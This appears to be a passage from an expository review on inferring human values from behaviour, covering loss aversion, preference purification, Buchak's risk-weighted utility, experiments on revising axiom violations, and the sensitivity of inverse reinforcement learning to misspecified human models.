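People also disagree about how many assumptions a learner needs. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader argued that a few obvious assumptions are enough. If someone picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, the learner can discard any reward function that favours the stabbing. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to exclude, but that a vast number of wrong ones would remain. Neither had a worked-out list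 of assumptions to test.

### The same planner and known rewards

The experiments by Shah and colleagues in the previous section also relied on normative assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption does not explain why the person refused the coin flip, since they could have a loss-averse planner in every task or a kinked reward function in every task.

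The first of their two further assumptions, near-optimality, rules out the negated pair but tends to make the learner count loss aversion as a value. Under the second, that rewards are known in some tasks, the classification depends on whoever records those rewards. The learner will treat loss aversion as a bias if they record a $100 loss as −100, and as a value if they record it as −225.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that people improve with practice, rather than that they act near-optimally. Under that assumption, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring rewards and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. A system that infers values this way has to treat people's long-run behaviour as evidence of what they want, so it would count any loss aversion that survived long experience as a value.

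### Statements as well as choices

The theorem also applies to what people say, because statements are behaviour too. The person who refused the coin flip could say whether they consider the refusal a mistake, but a learner could treat that statement, and everything else people say, as an action chosen for its effects, as voters might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case, and does not claim to know which is real. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner generalises correctly. It can then interpret psychology papers and other writing about human values as intended. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are so entangled in the brain that a few examples aren't enough for the learner to tell them apart, and it makes serious errors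 on any case that nobody has labelled.

Asking people to label which statements are honest does not solve the problem, because the labels are statements too, so a learner still has to assume that some kinds of statement are trustworthy. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people often discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preference is the same in both, the difference must come from bias. This method adds the assumption that biases vary more between the two sources than preferences do.

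Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider a learner that gets conflicting reward functions from two sources because its model of at least one source is wrong. They argue that the learner should fall back on a wider range of reward functions. This reduces the harm from a wrong model, but the learner still cannot tell whether the refusal of the bet or a later statement of regret reflects what the person values.

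### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether a learner could use the process that produces behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls instead of folding. Two exactly opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the better hand.

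If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. An observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain doesn't come with such labels.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm may not be enough to separate its values from its biases. In Armstrong's post on assigning values to humans, an agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent's complete algorithm is compatible with the switch having overridden its real preference, freed it to act on that preference, or changed what it wants.

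### Choices under uncertainty

Uncertain choices can reveal values that easy choices do not. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack.

They assign a loss of c to an unnecessary treatment and a loss of 1 − c to a missed heart attack. The best rule is to treat a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 20% therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient obviously did or did not have a heart attack, all doctors would make the same decisions, and an observer could not learn c.

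The number of decisions m that guarantees an estimate within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

where p_c measures how common borderline cases are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the number is 738.

The method can also handle some systematic errors. For example, a doctor under pressure might ignore all test results except blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which data the doctor uses, the same formula applies. If not, the observer can still recover c under an extra technical condition, but needs to see many more decisions. If the observer assumed only that the doctor's decisions were within some small margin of the best possible, several values of c would fit even unlimited data.

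Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor minimises expected loss, and leave prospect theory to later work. The values inferred from the doctor's treatment threshold depend on that assumption. Suppose a doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but distorts the probabilities of both errors according to prospect theory's 1992 curve for losses. This doctor starts treating patients when the probability of a heart attack is about 12%, instead of 20%. An observer who assumes the doctor uses accurate probabilities will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack about 7.5 times as bad. A doctor who did hold that view, and didn't distort probabilities, would treat exactly the same patients. An observer therefore can't tell from the doctor's decisions how much of the threshold comes from values and how much from probability weighting.

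### Testing for a bias by changing the outcomes

An observer may learn more by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 50% and 25% of the time, and the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user with the same initial beliefs whose options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, so the AI system cannot tell the two users apart however long it watches their choices.

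Biechy and colleagues prove that an intervention can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The AI system makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a confident user with confirmation bias reinterprets the failures and keeps choosing it. The proof assumes that the system knows what form the bias would take and what the user believed beforehand.

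The test can fail for biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure will react to the forced failures as an unbiased user does. Interventions also cannot separate a loss-averse planner from a kinked reward function, because both lead to the same choice in every situation, including those an experimenter creates.

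## The view that risk attitudes are part of what people value

A person's choices cannot show whether they refuse a favourable bet because their planner is loss-averse or because their reward function gives losses more weight. A designer who calls loss aversion a bias is therefore making a judgement about what the person should want. Some philosophers and economists object that this judgement is often wrong. Caution about losses may not be a mistake, and if it isn't, a system that removes it acts on the designer's values instead of the person's.

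The same dispute arises in behavioural welfare economics, where economists try to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. They usually treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what each person would have chosen without them.

### The case for correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, developed such a method for professionals who decide on someone else's behalf. An example is a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to an earlier survey. Bleichrodt and colleagues take expected utility as the right standard for the physician's decision, but not as a description of how the patient answered. They use cumulative prospect theory to infer the patient's utilities from the answers, and leave out probability weighting and loss aversion when they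 calculate the best treatment.

Suppose the survey is meant to find out how much the patient values 17 more years of life. It could ask what certain number of years would be as good as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. Or it could ask what chance of 40 years, with death as the alternative, would be as good as 17 certain years. If the patient maximised expected utility, both questions would give the same result. Suppose instead that the patient values every year equally, but has the 1992 parameters for loss aversion and probability weighting:

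1. In the first question, every outcome is a gain compared with death. The even chance has a weight of 0.421, so the patient answers 0.421 × 40, or about 17 years. An analyst who assumes expected utility gives 17 years a utility of 0.50, on a scale where death is 0 and 40 years is 1.
2. In the second question, the patient treats the certain 17 years as the reference point, so death counts as a loss. The patient asks for a 70% chance of 40 years, and the analyst now gives the same 17 years a utility of 0.70.
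3. An analyst who allows for probability weighting and loss aversion gets a utility of about 0.42 from both answers.

Now suppose the patient will live 17 years without treatment, and the treatment offers a 60% chance of living 40 years but otherwise kills the patient. The uncorrected analysis recommends the treatment if it uses the first answer and rejects it if it uses the second. The corrected analysis recommends it either way. Bleichrodt and colleagues found in an experiment that the correction removed the discrepancies between answers to the two kinds of question. They would still rather interview people and let them reconsider inconsistent answers, and they propose the correction for cases where that is impossible.

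The agreement between the corrected answers is evidence that prospect theory describes them well, but it does not show that the patient was wrong to dread death more than they hoped for extra years. After the correction, the patient, who asked for a 70% chance, would get a treatment with a 60% chance. An assistant would similarly impose a risk that a user had rejected if it decided that loss aversion explained their refusal to bet money on a coin flip and then accepted the bet for them.

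### The supposed rational agent inside each person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that such corrections rest on a false picture of people, in which a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent sees and does. "Preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is the attempt to find out what this inner agent wants. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

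One example is an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference is hard to justify. But we can't tell from the inconsistency whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

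Even a person with no limits on their reasoning might not know the right price. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but may still find that nothing settles which matters more. In that case, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, and removing all of Joe's mistakes would not uncover a stable preference between cake and fruit.

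Infante and colleagues make a similar argument about Allais's problem. Cumulative prospect theory explains the usual choices by the large drop in decision weight between a 100% chance and a 99% chance. Bleichrodt and colleagues' method treats this drop as an error, but the experimenter has just told people the probabilities. People would be making an error if they were trying to calculate expected utility and had put in the wrong numbers. Infante and colleagues think it is implausible that people choose that way.

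The statistician Leonard Savage came to see such a choice as an error. He first made Allais's choices, even though they broke the axioms (basic rules of rational choice) of his own theory. He then pictured the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so by his axioms only tickets 1 to 11 matter. The choice over those tickets is the same in both pairs. Considering only those tickets, Savage preferred the safer gamble, so he reversed his second choice.

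Infante and colleagues do not dispute this, but point out that Savage reached his answer by reflection, not proof. Another person could reflect in a different order and reverse the first choice instead. Savage's story shows that someone who accepts the axioms can settle on preferences that obey them, but not that everyone who makes Allais's choices already has such underlying preferences.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households often overpay for energy because tariffs are complicated, and nobody prefers to pay more for the same energy. Infante and colleagues also accept a more modest use of Bleichrodt and colleagues' method, which they call regularisation. A physician who needs consistent numbers may adjust a patient's answers to get them, without claiming that the adjusted numbers are what the patient really wanted. The recommended treatment would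 be the same either way, but if the patient woke up and refused it, the physician could not cite a hidden preference against the refusal.

Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This avoids the dubious psychology of an inner agent. But coherence alone does not determine which of two conflicting preferences to correct, such as those in the patient's two answers.

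### Buchak's defence of risk-weighted choice

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility is too narrow a standard of rationality to begin with. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak allows a rational person to have a risk attitude in addition to utilities and beliefs. The person ranks the possible outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

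REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

The person is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, and each further term adds a possible improvement. The risk function r determines how much a given chance of an improvement counts. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's utility.

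This can explain why the diners Nate and Kate choose differently. Suppose that both give the mediocre restaurant a utility of 1, the fashionable one 2.5 and no dinner 0, and that the fashionable one has a table half the time. Nate, with r(p) = p, values the chance of a table at 1.25, so he tries the fashionable one. Kate, with r(p) = p², values it at 0.25 × 2.5, or about 0.63, so she books the mediocre one. They agree about the food and the odds, and on Buchak's account neither has made a mistake.

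The same function is consistent with Allais's choices. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.99. In the second pair, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020. A person with this function therefore prefers the certain million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second, as most people do.

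Clatterbuck and colleagues divide the arguments for expected utility into two kinds. Some derive it from axioms that seem reasonable, and others rely on the fact that people who follow it do better in the long run. Buchak rejects one of the axioms. The long-run argument is weaker for decisions a person faces only once, such as whether to have a dangerous operation.

For gains, Buchak's formula has the same form as cumulative prospect theory, with r in place of the weighting function w. Prospect theory uses the function to describe how people respond to probabilities, whether or not they should, while Buchak treats it as part of how a person rationally decides which risks are worth taking. Even if a learner fits the curve perfectly, the fit does not show which of these the function represents.

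*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, questions whether preferences are the right target for AI systems and denies that rationality requires people to maximise expected utility. It argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that some values cannot be traded off on a single scale. For example, a parent may refuse to gamble with the family's savings out of a sense of duty. A learner that recorded this as a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 might apply the same factor to the parent's holiday bookings, where no duty is involved.

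### Probability weighting, loss aversion and the reference point

Some components of prospect theory are more plausibly values than others. The component that is most plausibly an error is a false belief about a probability. Someone who thinks that a 1% risk is a 4% risk will pay too much for insurance by their own standards, and would want to know. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin that corrects only this kind of mistake. It infers a person's beliefs from their bets, compares them with the true frequencies, and works out what the person would have chosen with accurate beliefs.

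Someone who knows that a risk is 1% but still gives it a weight of 4% is a harder case. On the 1992 curve for losses, cutting a risk from 1% to zero has about four times the weight of cutting it from 11% to 10%. A person might defend this by saying that eliminating a risk brings peace of mind, which reducing it does not. Buchak's theory permits this pattern, while expected utility treats the two reductions as equal. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell a deliberate weighting of risks from a simple error in reasoning about probability, and the insurance choices of American households described earlier have the same ambiguity.

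People can be loss-averse without having any false belief about the odds. If losing $100 makes someone miserable for a week, that misery is a real harm. The case for correcting loss aversion is stronger if the person wrongly expects to be miserable, or if they never see the individual losses, as when an assistant reports only the total of 100 coin flips.

The reference point is the hardest component to defend when it depends on wording alone. Few people would say, on reflection, that a treatment is better because the doctor described it in terms of survival instead of death. But many reference points come from the person's life. A tenant who needs $1,000 for rent has a good reason to treat $900 as a loss. When the reference point is arbitrary, someone still has to decide which of the conflicting answers to keep. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, approaches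 in the field differ mainly in how they infer values from choices. Some assume that a person's real preferences do not depend on context, and others assume that the consumer is sovereign.

### Whether people revise choices that break the axioms

If people regret breaking the rules of expected utility once they notice it, their own judgement justifies an assistant in correcting them. Slovic and Tversky tested for such regret in 1974 by giving 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showing them an argument against their choice, and letting them choose again. The choices that break expected utility remained the most common. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments meeting modern standards have confirmed the result.

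Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a different conclusion. They asked 110 people, mostly students, which of several abstract rules they wanted their choices to follow. Any rule a participant selected might later be used to choose for them, with real money at stake. About 85% selected each of the standard axioms, and only about 10% selected the opposite rules. The participants then chose between gambles that tend to produce violations of the axioms. Afterward, they saw each conflict between their choices and the rules they had selected, and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

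Over all 468 conflicts, people changed their gambles to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict alone 37% of the time. The results varied widely between axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed gambles | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same choice gets the same answer each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | An option chosen from three is also chosen from two of them | 78% | 2% | 19% |
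| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Changing a part that both gambles share does not change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble does not change the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | A gamble with better chances at every prize level wins | 29% | 21% | 49% |

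Allais's choices violate both independence and branch independence. People changed their gambles in only a third of conflicts with independence, and the figures for branch independence come from only 22 conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with the axiom. They changed them just as often when the gambles conflicted with the opposite rule, even though that rule makes little sense. This suggests that some people went along with whatever rule they had selected.

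The online test also included questions that measure whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. People who scored below average on these questions were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop the independence axiom (36% compared with 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If violations of the axiom were slips that careful thinkers notice, we would expect the higher scorers to be the ones who favored changing their gambles.

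Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data by comparing each axiom separately with its opposite. They found robust evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for the latter, though the effects were smaller. They found no such evidence for the other four axioms, including independence. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out, so people who don't revise their choices don't necessarily endorse them.

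As long as the reference point stays fixed, cumulative prospect theory gives each gamble a single value, so it obeys both of the axioms that people reliably want to follow. It violates independence and branch independence. The best evidence that people regard their own axiom violations as mistakes therefore concerns violations that probability weighting does not cause.

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design in several ways. They removed the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look more attractive, and let everyone revise their choices, including people who had not selected the axiom. They also laid the gambles out so that people could see what each would pay on the same draw. One pair looked like this:

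| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble is better by the standard of stochastic dominance. Both offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. Someone might still pick the second to avoid the regret of getting nothing in the last column when they could have had €30.

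About a quarter of the patterns that Herweg and colleagues observed were violations with a clear interpretation. They classified nearly 70% of these as intentional, because the person kept the choice and did not endorse the axiom in the end, and the rest as mistakes, which people corrected. These percentages do not apply to risky choices in general, because the researchers picked gambles that give people a reason to break the axioms. The researchers also did not test the general independence axiom. But the results show that the share of "mistakes" depends heavily on how an experimenter presents the rules and the choices.

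Neither of these experiments included negative prizes, so the results don't directly show whether people would stand by their loss aversion.

### Caution as protection against ruin

Some behaviour that looks like loss aversion needs no correction because it is the best way to pursue an ordinary goal. The agents in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* maximise expected reward but can be ruined. In the main example, a safe action adds 1 to what the agent has. A risky action adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise takes away 30, for an average gain of 5.1. If the agent falls to zero, the run ends with a penalty of 100. The best policy is to take the safe action in the first 30 levels, where a single loss would mean ruin, and the risky one above that.

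The paper measures the agent's sensitivity to losses by dividing the fall in long-run value after a loss by the rise after a win. Far from ruin, when the risky action has the higher average gain, this ratio settles at

λ̄ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

Here r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

d · [p · z + (1 − p) · z^(−r)] = 1

where p is the chance of winning and d is the discount factor. In the example, r is 1.25 and d is 0.95, which makes z about 0.60 and λ̄ about 2.23. If wins and losses are the same size, the formula reduces to 1/z. With the same discount factor, λ̄ is then 1.55 for a 55% chance of winning, 2.14 for 65% and 4.34 for 80%. The asymmetry therefore does not depend on losses being larger than wins.

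The closeness of 2.23 to the human figure of 2.25 means little, since other odds would give a very different ratio. The ratio also does not measure reluctance to gamble, because this agent always takes the risky action when it is far from ruin. A person who valued each dollar equally, except for weighting losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, would value the same gamble at 0.65 × 24 − 2.25 × 0.35 × 30, or about −8, and refuse it. The paper warns against treating λ̄ as an estimate of the psychological parameter.

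A second, more useful example shows what the agent does near ruin when conditions are getting worse. The safe action loses 16, while the risky one has a 40% chance of winning 30 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent takes the risky action at the 16 levels closest to zero, where the safe action would ruin it at once. An observer who saw only the average losses would call this reckless.

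The model has only one quantity, two actions and one ruin threshold, and it leaves out probability weighting and the effects of wording. The paper does not claim that human loss aversion is optimal, and protection against ruin cannot explain why someone with ample savings refuses a coin flip that pays $200 or costs $100. But before an assistant corrects a user's caution, it can check whether the caution protects them from ruin. If a user refuses bets because one bad month would mean losing their home, the caution should fade as their savings grow. An assistant would miss this change if it had stored the caution as a fixed taste, and dismissing the caution as a bias could lead it to take risks that lose the user their home.

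### What an assistant should do

An assistant that acts for someone can copy their risk attitude, correct it, ask about it or use a default. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that this choice matters for trust because people's risk attitudes strongly affect which actions they approve of.

To respect users by copying their risk attitudes, an assistant first has to learn what those attitudes are. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider learning them from the user's behaviour, direct instructions and stated preferences. They warn that choices between imaginary gambles do not predict real choices well and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. As a starting point, they propose sorting users into general risk classes instead of learning a detailed model of each user.

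Two users may also be cautious for different reasons. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish people who dislike not knowing the probabilities from people who want above all to avoid the worst outcome. Accurate odds might persuade the first kind to accept a bet that the second would still refuse. Others ignore very unlikely outcomes, good or bad. An assistant that recorded only that a user was risk-averse could not predict how any of these users would respond to new information.

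Correcting a user is easiest to justify when the user has a fact wrong. An assistant that has the true probability of a claim should use it, because copying the user's false belief helps nobody. Overruling a user who knows the odds and still dislikes the gamble is much harder to justify, because the evidence on revised choices does not show that most such people would be glad to have been overruled.

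An assistant could ask people what they want instead of guessing. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ask people to make risky choices, show them which ones are inconsistent with a set of axioms, and let them reconsider. They regard the reconsidered choices as a better guide to what people want than the first ones. An assistant could similarly let the patient reconsider the two answers about 17 years of life, or show a user both the result of one coin flip and the likely total from 100.

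The way an assistant asks can also change the answer. Infante and colleagues cite Hausman and Brynn Welch's distinction between rational persuasion and "shaping", which exploits flaws in people's decision-making to steer them towards an option. An assistant that describes a bet only in terms of gains, because it knows the user will then accept, is shaping the choice. Describing the bet in terms of losses as well would reduce this problem, although the user may then find they have no settled preference. Asking also takes time, so an assistant can't do it for every small decision.

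Defaults are therefore unavoidable, and developers share responsibility for them. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an AI agent's reckless attitude to risk can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. They consider duties of care to users as well as harms to other people, which a user's consent does not excuse. They also ask whether developers should make their systems more risk-averse by default.

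An assistant that was cautious about all risks by default and refused those 100 coin flips would give up $5,000 on average. The ruin model suggests a default that is cautious about losses the user could not recover from and close to neutral about small ones that average out.

The assistant can combine these options in the insurance example, where a user offers $25.50 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000. It can tell them that the expected loss is $10, check whether they overestimated the risk and ask whether losing $1,000 would cause them serious trouble. If they understand all this and still want to pay, the assistant should buy the insurance.

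## How much an imperfect model of the human costs

A learner's model of how people choose will never be exact. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, designers can improve the model gradually and expect better results. But if a small error can reverse what the learner infers about a person's values, even a careful model of loss aversion may be unsafe to rely on. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

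### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Designers usually judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans explain why this test can fail. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will be right on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal but has a few details of the plan wrong might mispredict two days, and so score worse. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the model with the better score will predict that the person carries on with the boring work.

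Long-term plans are hard to spot in the available data. Internet companies have short records of many people but few complete records of any one person. A record might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the internship that followed.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a learner that watches Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. The learner is given the work's utility to her, −1, and has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational person who cared about finishing would start at once, so after six days of waiting, a learner that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. When she finally does the work, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because it now attributes her behaviour on all nine days to noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting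 never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

Risk attitudes could be just as easy to miss, because many everyday choices involve little risk. If only 2 of 100 observed choices depend on whether a person is loss-averse, a learner that ignores loss aversion can still predict the other 98. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and focusing on their accuracy.

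### A tiny difference that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the human. A list of numbers, θ, describes the reward function. The learner picks the θ that makes the person's actions most likely under its model, and the error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between that θ and the true one.

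They measure the error in the model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. For example, if a person refuses a bet 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026

Their first theorem covers problems with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by no more than that limit but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. Every observed action is the one that this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

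For example, suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner's model predicts that people who want a high setting lean slightly towards 1, and people who want a low setting lean slightly towards 0. The model is right except that people who want a low setting are 1,000 times as likely as it predicts to choose a setting in one window near 1, a billionth of the dial wide. This error affects about one choice in a million. But if the learner sees a single choice and it falls in that window, the choice is strong evidence that the person wants a low setting, and the learner concludes that they want a high one.

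Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely to be chosen as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla.

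Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the model's divergence from the person, averaged over the situations the person meets. With unlimited data, the reasoning takes three steps:

1. The learner chooses a wrong θ only if it fits the behaviour at least as well as the true θ does.
2. Nothing fits the behaviour better than the person's real probabilities, so the wrong θ can improve the fit by at most D.
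3. Because of the bend, a θ at some distance from the learner's choice fits worse by at least c/2 times the square of that distance. The squared distance to the true θ therefore cannot exceed 2D/c.

In the example of the refused bet, let θ be the value of the bet and let β be 1. If the possible values of θ imply refusal rates between 20% and 80%, then c is 0.16 and the theorem limits the error to about 0.57. The actual error is 0.54, because a refusal rate of 70% implies a value of −0.85 and a rate of 80% implies −1.39. The theorem limits the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

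The condition can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also apply the theorem to two biases, false beliefs about probabilities and excessive discounting of the future, and prove that in both cases the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But the constants can be very large. In their gridworld, which has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit on the divergence is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs. An error of 0.01 gives a limit of 750, which guarantees almost nothing. The evidence that small biases do little harm therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

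### Tests in a gridworld and a landing game

In the gridworld tests, a simulated person tries to reach a goal without falling into lava, but slips and moves in the wrong direction 30% of the time. A square on the way offers a reward of 1. The learner has to infer the reward at the goal, which is 3. It assumes that the person is noisily rational, but the person either underestimates the chance of slipping or discounts the future too heavily.

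Hong and colleagues varied the strength of each bias in three versions of the grid. The reward error rose at most in proportion to the divergence. The divergence also predicted the damage better than the strength of the bias did. A mistake about slipping did the most harm in the version where it changed the person's behaviour the most.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game.

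Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models that blended this imitation with near-optimal play. As the share of human-like play increased, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learner had only one number to infer in each task. In the human test, each model in the series was a step directly towards the right one, so the estimates were likely to improve, whereas a real designer might correct one bias and introduce another. Still, the results agree with Chan and colleagues' simulations, in which a roughly correct model of a person's bias often helped a great deal.

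### A stricter standard

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines what it means for a learner to be robust to a wrong model of the person. The learner finds a reward function that fits the person's behaviour perfectly under its model. It is robust to a particular mistake in the model if every such reward function is equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

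Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes about human behaviour the usual models can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still rank every policy correctly if it has the wrong value of β, the parameter that sets how noisy the person's choices are, but not if it makes any other mistake. If it only needs to identify the best policies, the person must take the best action more often than any other, and take every action sometimes.

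This all-or-nothing definition treats a slight error like a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance between reward functions called STARC. It ignores changes that never affect how policies rank, and scales both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 means the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. A model is ε-robust to a mistake if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one.

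They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use because multiplying every reward by 1,000 can produce a large distance without changing the ranking of policies, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but lead to opposite behaviour. STARC avoids this problem because a small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one means that high regret is possible.

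Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the behaviour best, which is rarely true in practice, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

### What a slightly wrong probability can hide

By the stricter standard, tiny mistakes can be serious. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal chances, and the person values each at 1. The learner wrongly believes that A has a 51% chance, and it sees behaviour that fits an average reward of 1 for the action. Scoring both outcomes at 1 would explain this behaviour, but so would scoring A at 99 and B at −101, since 0.51 × 99 − 0.49 × 101 = 1. At the true odds, the action's average reward under the second scoring is −1, so the learner could end up avoiding something the person likes.

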